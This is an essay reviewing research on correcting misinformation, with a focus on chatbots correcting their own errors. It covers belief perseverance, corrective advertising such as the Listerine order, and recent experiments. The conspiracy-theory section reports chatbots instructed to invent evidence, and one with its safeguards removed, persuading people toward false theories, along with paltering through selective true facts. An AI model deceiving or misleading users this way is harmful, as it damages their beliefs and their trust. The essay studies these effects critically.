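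The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler reported a different kind of backfire in 2010. In their experiments, factual corrections in realistic news articles sometimes strengthened a misperception among people whose politics inclined them towards it. The proposed cause was resistance to an unwelcome message, so leaving out the myth would not necessarily prevent this backfire.

Later research found little sign of either effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes replications by Wood and Porter that covered thousands of people and dozens of polarised issues. In these, corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts. Wahlheim and colleagues cite several rigorous tests that did not find familiarity backfire.

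Swire-Thompson and colleagues' corrections all repeated the false claim, so their study helps test whether such repetition strengthens belief. After a month, when people should have been most likely to find the claim familiar but forget the correction, average belief was still below its starting point. About 10% of people believed the claims more than they had at first. But ratings fluctuate from month to month even without a correction, so these increases are not evidence that the corrections caused harm.

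Repeating the falsehood in a correction can even help. Wong and colleagues compared two corrections of a report that someone had deliberately lit a fire. One said only that investigators had concluded that lightning was the cause. The other also reminded readers of the original report and said that authorities had ruled it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the false cause averaged 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with the first correction and 0.49 with the second.

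The reminder also made students more likely to recall the false cause, yet they relied on it less. They recalled the true cause better, and they mentioned that the explanation had changed in 53% of cases, compared with 32% without the reminder. The usual explanation is that seeing both versions together helps people notice the conflict and remember one as the replacement for the other. Wong and colleagues tested people soon after they read the passages, so their results don't show whether this advantage lasts.

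However, a correction that repeats a false claim should also give the true version. In a pilot experiment with about 300 people, Wahlheim and colleagues found that corrections repeating a false headline lowered immediate belief in it more than corrections that gave only the true version. But people were worst at remembering that a headline had been corrected when the correction only repeated it with a "false" label, and best when the true version followed the labelled headline. The combined format takes longer to read, which may explain some of its advantage.

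Current advice is therefore to state the false claim, mark it clearly as false and give the true account with it. The concern that repeating a claim makes it more familiar is a better reason for caution when the audience has never heard the claim. It applies less to a user who heard the claim from the chatbot five minutes earlier and is already familiar with it.

Chatbots can still meet resistance when they try to persuade people. In the experiment by Wise and colleagues, 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that framed accurate information neutrally or in line with particular values. One-third of conservatives resisted a chatbot that favoured lower spending, over half of liberals resisted one that favoured higher spending, and some people reinforced their original position. Wise and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but the chatbot was not correcting a factual error.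 The result is better evidence of how people react to an argument against their values than of whether a chatbot can take back a false claim.

### One mistake or twenty

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that they don't need a visa. It might say so once and correct itself in the next reply, or it might repeat the claim over twenty turns while helping to choose flights, book hotels and plan the first day. Applying the research on headlines and news stories to these conversations requires inference, because none of those experiments tested a chatbot that kept repeating its own error.

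The twenty turns might take an hour, but that extra time probably matters little. The repetition is more likely to make the second error harder to undo. Wahlheim and colleagues note that the continued influence effect varies with how often people have encountered the false information. Each mention should make the claim of visa-free entry more familiar, even though a chatbot repeating itself adds no evidence. The twentieth mention may not add as much familiarity as the second.

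Some of the twenty replies may also rely on the false claim without stating it. If the chatbot recommends a last-minute flight because "there's no paperwork to worry about", the traveller has to infer that no visa is needed. Rich and Zaragoza's earlier study, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, found that corrections worked much less well when a news story had only implied the false information. A chatbot correcting itself after twenty turns should therefore say outright that the traveller needs a visa and that it was wrong to say otherwise, then go through the plans that depended on the mistake. Otherwise the traveller may accept the correction and still keep the last-minute flight.

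The chatbot could instead begin by asking what the traveller remembers about the entry rules. Experiments by Kemp and colleagues, described by Wahlheim and colleagues, suggest that this would work better than restating the error if the chatbot had made it only once. People who had seen a false headline once had more accurate memories if they were prompted to recall the false detail before the correction, rather than shown it. When they had seen the headline twice, showing the detail worked better. A conversation differs from a list of headlines in many ways, but for an error repeated over twenty turns, it seems safer for the chatbot to restate the false claim.

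A single correction may not last in either case. After twenty turns of planning, the traveller has many memories that fit visa-free travel and perhaps only one that contradicts it. The chatbot could repeat the correction whenever the trip comes up again, which a fact-checker usually can't do for someone who has read a headline and moved on. This works only if the chatbot still has access to the correction and doesn't bring back the error from a stored note.

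## False test scores and Listerine: sources that withdrew their own claims

A chatbot that takes back its own mistake has to convince someone it has just misled. Psychologists face the same problem whenever they deceive volunteers in an experiment, and so do advertisers when US regulators order them to correct their own claims, as has sometimes happened since the 1970s. Psychologists generally want the correction to work, but an advertiser may sell more if it fails.

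### Invented test scores

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The volunteers believed the task measured their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters decided at random who would succeed, regardless of their answers, and later explained this to the volunteers.

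The volunteers understood and accepted the explanation, but the scores continued to affect them. Those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly, and still expected to do better in future. People who had only watched a volunteer receive the score and the explanation also kept a distorted view of her ability.

Psychologists call this belief perseverance, meaning that a belief survives after someone has discredited the evidence for it. It resembles the continued influence effect, except that the experimenters here withdrew the entire basis for the belief, while the police in the warehouse fire story withdrew one detail of a longer report.

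Ross and colleagues compared two kinds of debriefing. In an outcome debriefing, the experimenter says that the score was false and determined by chance. In a process debriefing, the experimenter also describes belief perseverance and explains that a false score can keep distorting people's view of themselves. The two groups still viewed their ability differently after the outcome debriefing, but the process debriefing generally removed the difference.

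McFarland, Cheam and Buehler repeated the experiment in 2007 and found a similar pattern, but they also tried a third debriefing. Miketta (2018) explains in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* that the experimenters told people their score was invalid and so was the test, because judging the notes didn't measure any real ability. This removed the false beliefs more effectively than the process debriefing did, and only this version stopped people from dwelling on their result afterwards.

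The outcome debriefing may therefore have failed in 1975 partly because it was incomplete. A volunteer who learns that her low score was invented may still think that the test works and that she has a real score. McFarland and colleagues suspected that people try to guess this real score, starting from the false one. A volunteer who also learns that the test measures nothing would know that there is no real score to guess.

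Suppose a chatbot tells a job applicant they have a 20% chance of an interview, then says the figure was wrong. The applicant may still settle on a nearby figure, such as 25%. If the chatbot has no sound way of estimating the chance, it should say so.

Miketta tested the third debriefing on feedback that people care about more. In one study, students took a supposed IQ test of 12 very hard word puzzles. An experimenter marked it with a red pen and acted surprised at how few they had solved, and a fake journal article exaggerated how well other students did. A comparison group tried easier puzzles and received no score. Among students who had not yet read the debriefing, self-esteem about their own performance averaged 3.16 for those who took the fake IQ test and 3.54 for the comparison group. Among those who had read it, the averages were 3.19 and 3.60, so the debriefing had not narrowed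 the gap.

In later studies, neither debriefing people in person nor asking them to write a self-affirming essay solved the problem. Some of the harm lasted at least a day.

This is weaker evidence about false beliefs than it may seem, because the students given the hard puzzles really had struggled. They solved 1.25 puzzles on average, compared with 9.14 in the comparison group, and learning that the puzzles were unusually difficult could not change that. Miketta also focused on mood and self-esteem, which may stay low even when a person fully accepts that the test was fake.

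### Explaining a false finding in one's own words

People can also build on a falsehood by working out why it might be true. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave Stanford students case histories of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and half that he preferred cautious ones.

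Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Those explaining why risk-takers succeed often described a firefighter braving danger to rescue people while a timid colleague stood by. Those explaining the opposite often described a firefighter who weighed the risks before acting, and a colleague who rushed in and endangered others. The researchers then revealed that the case histories were fictitious and that they didn't know whether risk-takers made better firefighters.

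The table gives results from the second of two experiments, with 60 students. Each gap is the difference between the average answers of students who had read that risk-takers succeed and students who had read that cautious people do. Each student's version was chosen at random, so the gap measures the effect of the false evidence. The percentages are residual shares, meaning the gap after debriefing divided by the gap without it.

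| What the students estimated | No debriefing | Debriefing, no written explanation | Debriefing after a written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often successful firefighters choose risk than unsuccessful ones (percentage points) | 111.4 | 53.5 (48%) | 74.3 (67%) |
| The same difference on five new test questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 36.0 (45%) | 67.6 (84%) |
| Whether four new trainees would succeed (score from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 0.8 (15%) | 3.8 (73%) |

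Writing an explanation made the false finding harder to undo, although the groups had only ten students each. The shares in the last column may also be too high, because nobody in the undebriefed groups had written an explanation, and writing one may have strengthened the belief before the debriefing, leaving more to undo. In the first experiment, where all the students who read the case histories wrote explanations, debriefing left between 57% and 71% of the gap, depending on the measure, but the experiment was too small to show that debriefing had any effect.

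Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. "Firefighters need courage" still sounds plausible after readers learn that the case histories were fictional. In the first experiment, beliefs survived better among students who had proposed a general principle like this than among those who had only restated the details of the two cases. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. One student who had read that risk-takers succeed warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

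A student could rationally keep some of the new belief. The researchers had withdrawn their evidence without saying the conclusion was false, and Anderson and colleagues accept that even a fictitious case can draw attention to a real mechanism. But the two groups held opposite beliefs because of an arbitrary assignment, so at least one must have moved away from the truth.

Later work that Miketta reviews suggests that a belief survives better when people explain it themselves than when they read an explanation, even a convincing one. A user may read a chatbot's reasons for a false claim or spend an evening developing their own. If they develop their own, the chatbot would have to address those reasons as well as the claim.

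Anderson and colleagues proposed asking people to explain why the opposite might be true. Miketta cites a 2010 study by Nestler in which this worked when people were asked for only a few reasons, but when they were asked for many, they held on to the original belief, perhaps because struggling to think of them made the opposite seem unlikely. A chatbot might do better to ask for one or two good reasons than a long list.

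### Saying exactly what was false

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, found that to correct themselves, people need to know which belief is false as well as understand how false beliefs form and survive. The success of process debriefing could otherwise suggest that understanding the process is enough.

In their second study, 439 students watched a video of a theft. Some then answered questions that falsely implied that the thief had taken a camera instead of a wallet and that a woman's grey jacket was red. Afterwards, some students received a typical debriefing, in which they learned that the study had included false information and why. Others received a longer one that also covered how memory errors arise and what harm they can do in eyewitness testimony. It identified the camera detail as false but didn't mention the jacket. A third group received no debriefing.

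About eight days later, the students answered the questions about the theft again. The table shows how many of those who had originally accepted the false detail still chose it.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (named in the longer debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (not named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The general lesson about memory did little to reduce the jacket error. In the suicide note experiments, each volunteer had received one false score and knew which belief to revise. After a long conversation with a chatbot, a user may not know which of its claims were wrong. A notice that "some answers last week contained errors" would resemble the typical debriefing.

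### The Listerine order

Corrective advertising requires a company to use new advertisements to correct its earlier false claims. Wilkie's *My Memorable Experiences as a Marketing Academic at the Federal Trade Commission* includes it among the new programmes of the 1970s at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. Critics had called for drastic changes at the agency, and some wanted it closed if it did not reform.

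In the leading case, *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order against the maker of Listerine. The company had advertised the mouthwash directly to consumers as a cold remedy since 1921. The FTC found that the mouthwash neither prevented colds nor made them milder. Viruses cause colds, and gargling doesn't get enough mouthwash to the places they infect.

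The company argued that the FTC could order it only to stop making the claim. The FTC replied that people would keep buying Listerine for colds because of what they had already heard, and cited the company's own market research. About 60% of consumers rated Listerine one of the best mouthwashes for colds and sore throats. About 70% remembered colds and sore throats as a main theme of its advertising, and 64% still did in summer, after roughly six months without such advertisements on air. One expert predicted that the belief would stay at about 60% for two years after the claims stopped. Another expected it to decline by no more than 5% a year.

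The court agreed that stopping the claims was not enough. A company that only has to stop can keep the customers it gained by deceiving them, and by the time an order takes effect it has probably finished the campaign. Judge Robb dissented, arguing that the FTC's powers covered only future violations. He also objected that truthful advertisements for Listerine as a breath freshener would have to carry a disclaimer about colds.

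Every Listerine advertisement now had to include a sentence telling consumers that the mouthwash neither helps to prevent colds and sore throats nor makes them milder. Printed advertisements had to set this sentence apart from the main text, in type at least as large. On television, viewers had to see and hear it, with no music or other sound in the background. The requirement would last until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, roughly one year's budget, however long that took. According to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

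The FTC wanted the correction to begin "Contrary to prior advertising", but the appeals court removed those words. It reasoned that they could only attract attention, which the rules on size and sound already did, or humiliate the company, which may have believed its claims. The words might also have helped people connect the correction with the advertisements they remembered, as a similar reminder did for readers in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

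### What happened to belief in Listerine

Armstrong, Gurol and Russ reported in 1981 that the false belief had declined by only 21% after an 18-month corrective campaign. If 60% of consumers believed it at the start, as the company's earlier surveys suggest, about 47% would still have believed it afterward.

The belief still declined faster than the FTC's experts had predicted it would without a correction. They expected it to fall by 5% a year, or 7% or 8% over the same period. But those were forecasts, and because the corrective campaign was national, no comparable group of consumers had missed it. Calculating how much of the belief created by the advertising remained would also require knowing how many people would have trusted mouthwash to fight colds if Listerine had never made the claim.

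The correction may have had only a modest effect partly because it gave no explanation. For years, the company had truthfully advertised that Listerine killed germs by the million, but the bacteria it killed had nothing to do with colds. A consumer who thought "germs cause colds, and this kills germs" had built an explanation much as the students in Anderson and colleagues' study had. The corrective sentence contradicted the consumer's conclusion without identifying the flaw in the reasoning.

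The rest of the advertising could reinforce that reasoning. The corrective commercial was essentially an earlier one about bad breath with the required sentence added. While the case was in court, the company advertised that Listerine killed the germs that cause bad breath. The D.C. Circuit had no reason to doubt this, but it noted that the emphasis on germs was closely tied to the old health claims.

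The campaign also had some effect on the company's reputation. Armstrong, Franke and Russ (1982), in *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image*, found a small but statistically significant drop in its image over four rounds of national telephone surveys conducted during the campaign.

The order required the company to spend a set amount on advertising. Its duty ended once it had spent the money, even if most people who had believed the claim still did. The FTC acknowledged that it might be impossible to calculate in advance how much advertising would be enough to correct the belief.

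### Pain pills and cigarettes

Later orders dealt with subtler claims. Advertisements for Doan's, a painkiller marketed for back pain, had implied that it worked better than other painkillers. Doan's did relieve pain, but the FTC (1999) noted that no scientific study had shown its active ingredient, magnesium salicylate, to be superior. The FTC ordered the manufacturer to include a disclaimer of superiority in future advertisements, and an appeals court upheld the order in *Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*. The company therefore had to correct a conclusion that viewers had inferred, which earlier research on news stories suggests is harder than correcting an explicit statement.

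The US tobacco companies had to correct much more. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish statements about the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, how cigarettes were designed to deliver nicotine, and second-hand smoke. The companies fought over the wording for years, and the statements did not begin to appear in newspapers and on television until late 2017. An appeals court removed a declaration that the companies had deliberately deceived the public, much as the Listerine court had removed "Contrary to prior advertising". The published statements did say that a federal court had ordered the companies to make them, so readers could tell that they were not ordinary advertisements.

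### Why psychologists can correct more than advertisers

An experimenter knows who heard the falsehood and can correct it with each person before they leave. Warner-Lambert had to broadcast its correction to whoever was watching, including people who had never believed the claim. A chatbot is closer to the experimenter, since it can correct a user in the same conversation. But if the user has left and doesn't come back, the chatbot's company must find another way to reach them.

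Experimenters also have time to describe how they chose the false score, say that the test was meaningless and answer questions, while viewers of the Listerine commercial heard a one-sentence correction. A chatbot can give an explanation as long as an experimenter's and adapt it to the user's stated reasons for believing the claim.

The advertisers had the advantage of repetition. Most debriefings happen once, and the studies of news headlines suggest that people may forget a correction within weeks. Listerine's correction ran for 18 months, but it followed some fifty years of advertising for the false claim and competed with the company's continued emphasis on germs.

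Psychologists gain nothing if a volunteer goes on believing an invented score, although they may keep a debriefing short for convenience. Warner-Lambert stood to lose sales if people understood the correction, which helps explain why the order even banned background music. An AI company needs its product to be accurate, but it also wants users to keep trusting it, and a general apology may damage that trust less than a list of false answers would. Yet Greenspan and Loftus's results suggest that the list would correct far more of the errors.

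## Conspiracy theories promoted by a chatbot and rebutted in a second conversation

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory then talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted the first one's false claims. Experimenters who deceive volunteers usually write the falsehood in advance and debrief everyone in much the same words, but here a language model produced both the falsehoods and the debriefing in live conversation.

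### How the experiments worked

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI tool summarised the description, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so starting everyone near the middle allowed a fairer comparison of persuasion towards and away from belief.

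The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. In the first two studies, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence, whichever side it argued. After up to ten messages, everyone rated the theory again.

People who had heard the case for the theory read a notice that the AI may have given them false or misleading information, and answered questions to show they had understood it. They then talked with a second chatbot, which was given the whole first conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions. It was instructed to identify the specific false claims, correct each one in detail and offer critical-thinking tools. After this second conversation, people rated the theory a third time.

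This correction is much more thorough than an outcome debriefing because it identifies each false claim. It isn't quite self-correction, though, because participants talked to a second assistant that disowned the first, even though the same model could generate both conversations.

One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the theory at 49. The rating rose to 99 after the first chatbot supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the second explained that the trails are ordinary contrails. Few people moved this far; in Study 1, only 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it.

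### Belief before and after the rebuttal

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Among people who heard the case for their theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average. It fell by 19.2 points after the rebuttal and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted the theories just as willingly. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 and ended 3.2 below the start. (The published rises and falls don't add up exactly to the end points.)

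With people's own first ratings as the baseline, the residual share is −43% (−5.8/13.6) in Study 1 and −27% (−3.2/11.9) in Study 2. On this measure, the rebuttal removed all of the added belief and some of the belief people started with.

These experiments had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, so the ratings might have drifted down anyway. In a similar experiment, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that belief in a conspiracy theory fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. With the same drift here, the shares would still be negative, at −29% and −14%.

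But returning belief to its starting level is a weak standard. Costello and colleagues had an AI system with web access check the chosen theories, and it classified 91% as false and 2% as true. Average belief in Study 1 began at about 55 and was still about 49 after the rebuttal, so the typical participant was again undecided about a theory that was probably false.

### People who heard only the case against

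The other half of the participants offer a stricter comparison, because a chatbot argued against their theory without one first arguing for it. Their belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level in Study 1 and 12.9 points below in Study 2. If the rebuttal had fully undone the deception, the misled group's belief might have ended equally far below its starting level.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
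| Change after the case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change from the start after the rebuttal | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Change after the case against the theory only | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Residual share, using people's own first ratings | −43% | −27% |
| Residual share, using people who heard only the case against | 6.3/25.7 = 25% | 9.7/24.8 = 39% |

These shares come from combining averages published by Costello and colleagues, who did not calculate the shares themselves. The gaps of 6.3 and 9.7 points look too large to be due to chance, given the margins of error. But they may not measure how much of the deception's effect remained, because the two groups received different kinds of rebuttal.

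The chatbot that argued against a theory from the outset tried to persuade people that the whole theory was false, whereas the chatbot in the second conversation had the task of correcting particular claims made in the first. A person could accept every correction and still think the theory was partly true. People could also end the second conversation after one message, while the first required at least two, and some may have been tired or annoyed by then.

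The chatbot arguing against the theories could lie too, and in Study 1 an automated fact-check rated 11.8% of its checkable claims as clearly false. It probably didn't need to lie to succeed, because belief still fell by 11.0 points in Study 3, where the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful.

A fairer test would give some of the misled people the same conversation as the other group. If they still ended up higher than that group, the difference would be much better evidence of continued influence. Until someone runs that test, the 25% and 39% figures are tentative.

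The third rating may also make the rebuttal look more successful than it was. People had just passed a check that they understood the AI had misled them, so they could easily guess which way their answer should move. Earlier research suggests that participants in anonymous online experiments don't usually adjust their answers to please researchers, but few experiments make the desired answer this obvious. People were also asked only about the theory itself, so the ratings don't show whether they still used the false evidence when reasoning about something else.

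### What a rebuttal needs

The second chatbot's corrections combined facts, conversation and advice, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The *Just the Facts* experiments tested this by removing one element at a time from conversations with people who already believed a conspiracy theory and rated their belief at about 80 on average.

A chatbot that argued with evidence lowered belief by 10.9 points. One that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points, even though it told more stories and appealed more to empathy. Halving the length of the conversation, presenting it as a debate, or telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. These comparisons could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

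In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's own reasons, with no back-and-forth, had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%).

Messages that aren't tailored to the person may be much less effective. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within days of each event, some people discussed their theory with a chatbot, and others read a list of 15 facts with citations. Belief ended about 7 points lower in the chatbot group than in a control group that had debated cats and dogs, but only about 1 point lower in the group that read the list.

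If a chatbot has misled users who have since left, the company might therefore do better to write to each of them about what they were told than to publish a general list of facts. It would need to have kept the conversations and to be confident that the new messages were right. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the chatbot trying to correct people's beliefs wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered him.

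People who have just learned that an AI lied to them may also be reluctant to believe another one. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that rebuttals worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI more, but still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. However, their low trust was a general attitude, and they had not just learned that a chatbot had lied to them.

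### True statements that mislead

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2, while its arguments against them lowered belief about as much as before.

Part of the reason was that the model did not really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Sometimes it began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. But the instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

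The remaining rise in belief is harder to correct than an ordinary error. The share of clearly false claims in the model's arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% in Study 2 to 5.9% in Study 3, which is probably less than one checkable false claim per conversation. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which psychologists call paltering. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so some of these theories may have had more true facts in their favour.

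Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a warehouse fire, and it answers that the owner increased the insurance a month earlier. This is true, but the owner does the same every year when the Christmas stock arrives. The user concludes that the owner started the fire. Because its statement was true, the chatbot can only correct this belief by identifying the conclusion it encouraged and supplying what it left out: "I made it sound as if the owner planned the fire. The insurance goes up every December, and nothing else points to arson."

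If a company had a fact-checking model search old conversations for false statements, the model would find nothing wrong with the insurance figure and would miss the problem. Rich and Zaragoza's work suggests that even a correction that targets the false conclusion itself may be less effective when the falsehood was implied rather than stated.

The second chatbot in Study 3 still had instructions to look for false claims, which were poorly suited to rebutting the first chatbot's half-truths, but belief in the conspiracy theory fell considerably after the rebuttal. The second chatbot may have supplied the missing context anyway, or argued against the theory in general. Costello and colleagues did not vary the rebuttal, so they can't say which kind of correction works best against claims that are true but misleading.

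Some newer models mostly refuse to promote conspiracy theories, which leaves fewer false beliefs to undo. Standard GPT-4o attempted to promote the theory in 97% of the relevant conversations in Study 2, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused in Study 4, which compared several models. Such refusals protect people from someone who instructs a chatbot to deceive them, but they offer little protection from a model's unintentional errors, because those involve no instruction to deceive that the model could refuse.

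### Effects that nobody measured again

In exploratory analyses of Study 1, the first conversation also changed people's belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot hadn't discussed. Their belief in these theories rose if the chatbot had argued for their own theory and fell if it had argued against it.

Trust in AI also rose, and more so among the people the chatbot had deceived. On a seven-point scale, it rose by 0.52 points after the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. The gap was similar in Study 2 but could have been due to chance. Participants in both studies also thought that the chatbot promoting the theory had better arguments and gave them more new information. This makes some sense, since they had picked theories they found half convincing, and only that chatbot agreed with them.

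Costello and colleagues asked participants about other conspiracy theories and their trust in AI before and after the first conversation, but not after the rebuttal. Someone who stopped believing in chemtrails may still have believed another theory slightly more than before the study, or the rebuttal may have reduced that belief too. Trust in AI could easily have fallen once participants learned they had been deceived, which would be a reasonable response.

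The false beliefs may have been less likely to spread to other people. The researchers also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory greatly improved the posts, while hearing the case for one had little effect. Someone who has moved from 55 to 69 on a theory may not feel sure enough to tell anyone about it. Limited spread would be somewhat reassuring, because a rebuttal reaches only the person in the conversation.

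### Weeks later

People gave their third rating straight after the rebuttal, and Costello and colleagues describe no later follow-up. This matters because in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiment, about half of the lost belief in false claims returned within a month.

An earlier experiment gives some reason to expect better results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories explained their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to answer it point by point. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Perhaps people remember a conversation about their own reasons better than a short correction to one of 16 claims.

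But those people had acquired their beliefs elsewhere, and the chatbot had only argued against them. In the newer experiments, the falsehood and the rebuttal both came from a chatbot, in the same sitting and in much the same style. A month later, someone might remember that an AI had explained chemtrails in detail but forget which AI, or what it concluded. People in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study often misremembered corrections in a similar way. However, someone who has held a belief for ten minutes has had little time to find support for it from friends, websites and later experience, so it may be less likely to return than one held for years.

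Costello, Rabb and colleagues contacted people again, but asked about different events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed their theory with the chatbot were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk conversations, people who had taken part in them were no less suspicious than others about a shooting at a church in Michigan. They scored 3.3 points lower on other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for who had come back. The researchers also estimated that 12% of each person's original change in belief carried over to their views of the church shooting, and 19% to their views of the other theories. These figures don't measure how much of the original correction survived.

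A lasting correction may not help people spot the next falsehood. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested 67 people three times over a month. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

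The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by about 21 percentage points. The researchers had removed the items it got wrong in testing, which gave it the advantage of always having the correct answer. When people judged new items after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fake items that they failed to recognise as fake.

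Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to rely on the chatbot. The evidence is limited because no group did the same task without AI, so boredom or fatigue could have caused the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot, also did not fall significantly. Still, there was no sign that a month of being corrected made anyone better at judging news alone. The critical-thinking tools that the second chatbot offered in Costello and colleagues' experiments may therefore have added little to its corrections.

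Rani and colleagues also included two items in the later sessions that people had seen in an earlier one, to test retention. Answers to these might have shown whether the chatbot's corrections lasted, but the researchers left them out of the analysis to focus on how people judged unfamiliar news.

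## A social chatbot that corrected its own health claims

In the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot reversed beliefs that the first had instilled, but the experiments didn't test whether the first could have reversed them itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared a chatbot's correction of its own mistake with corrections from two outside sources, and asked what people then thought of the chatbot.

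### Drew, Dr. Kerry and a webpage

Sen and Lee recruited 120 people online to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for its small talk. Drew asked how their day was going and whether they had a favourite dish, and said it liked Italian food. It then turned to health and falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated their belief in the claim from 1 to 7, chatted a little more, and then received a correction.

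The researchers randomly assigned participants, a third to each group, to receive the correction from Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage. The chatbots asked why the person believed the claim, answered with evidence and invited them to reconsider. Everyone then rated the claim again and rated Drew on seven-point scales.

| Who corrected the claim | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
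|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief could easily be due to chance (*p* = .64), but the differences in how people rated Drew probably were not (*p* between .02 and .04). Several people took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, but one person who heard the truth from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie.

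Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. But nobody rated Drew before the mistake, and Drew made the mistake with every group, so the rating of 5.59 could still be a drop. Some people in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully recovered.

The groups also differed in whether Drew acknowledged the error, not just in who delivered the correction. Drew did so in one group and never mentioned the error again in the other two. If Dr. Kerry had corrected the claim and Drew had then agreed, Drew's ratings might have been just as high.

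### How much of Drew's influence was left

A fall of nearly three points on a seven-point scale is large, but it doesn't show how much of Drew's influence the correction removed, because participants first rated the claim after Drew had made it. Sen and Lee had picked both claims from common health misconceptions. Someone who had believed since childhood that spinach is full of iron might have rated the claim at 6 both before and after Drew mentioned it, and at 3 after the correction. The correction would then have reduced a belief that Drew hadn't instilled.

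Calculating a residual share would require a group that never heard the claim from Drew, which the study lacked. The study also had no group that heard the claim without a correction, so some of the fall might have come from thinking about the question twice.

The results also don't establish Sen and Lee's claim that the three corrections worked equally well. Their test statistics imply that they analysed about 102 of the 120 people, in groups of 33 to 36. Based on the published averages and spreads, Drew's correction could plausibly have lowered belief by anywhere from 1.1 points less to 0.7 points more than Dr. Kerry's, and from 0.6 points less to 0.9 points more than the webpage's.

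*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood. This gives some reason to expect self-correction to have an advantage for chatbots too, but Sen and Lee's experiment was too small to confirm or contradict that. It also measured belief only within a single short session, so it can't show whether people would later believe the false claim again.

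### Does it help to like the chatbot?

People who reported telling Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only if Drew made the correction. The correlation was 0.38 in that group, compared with −0.12 for Dr. Kerry and −0.02 for the webpage.

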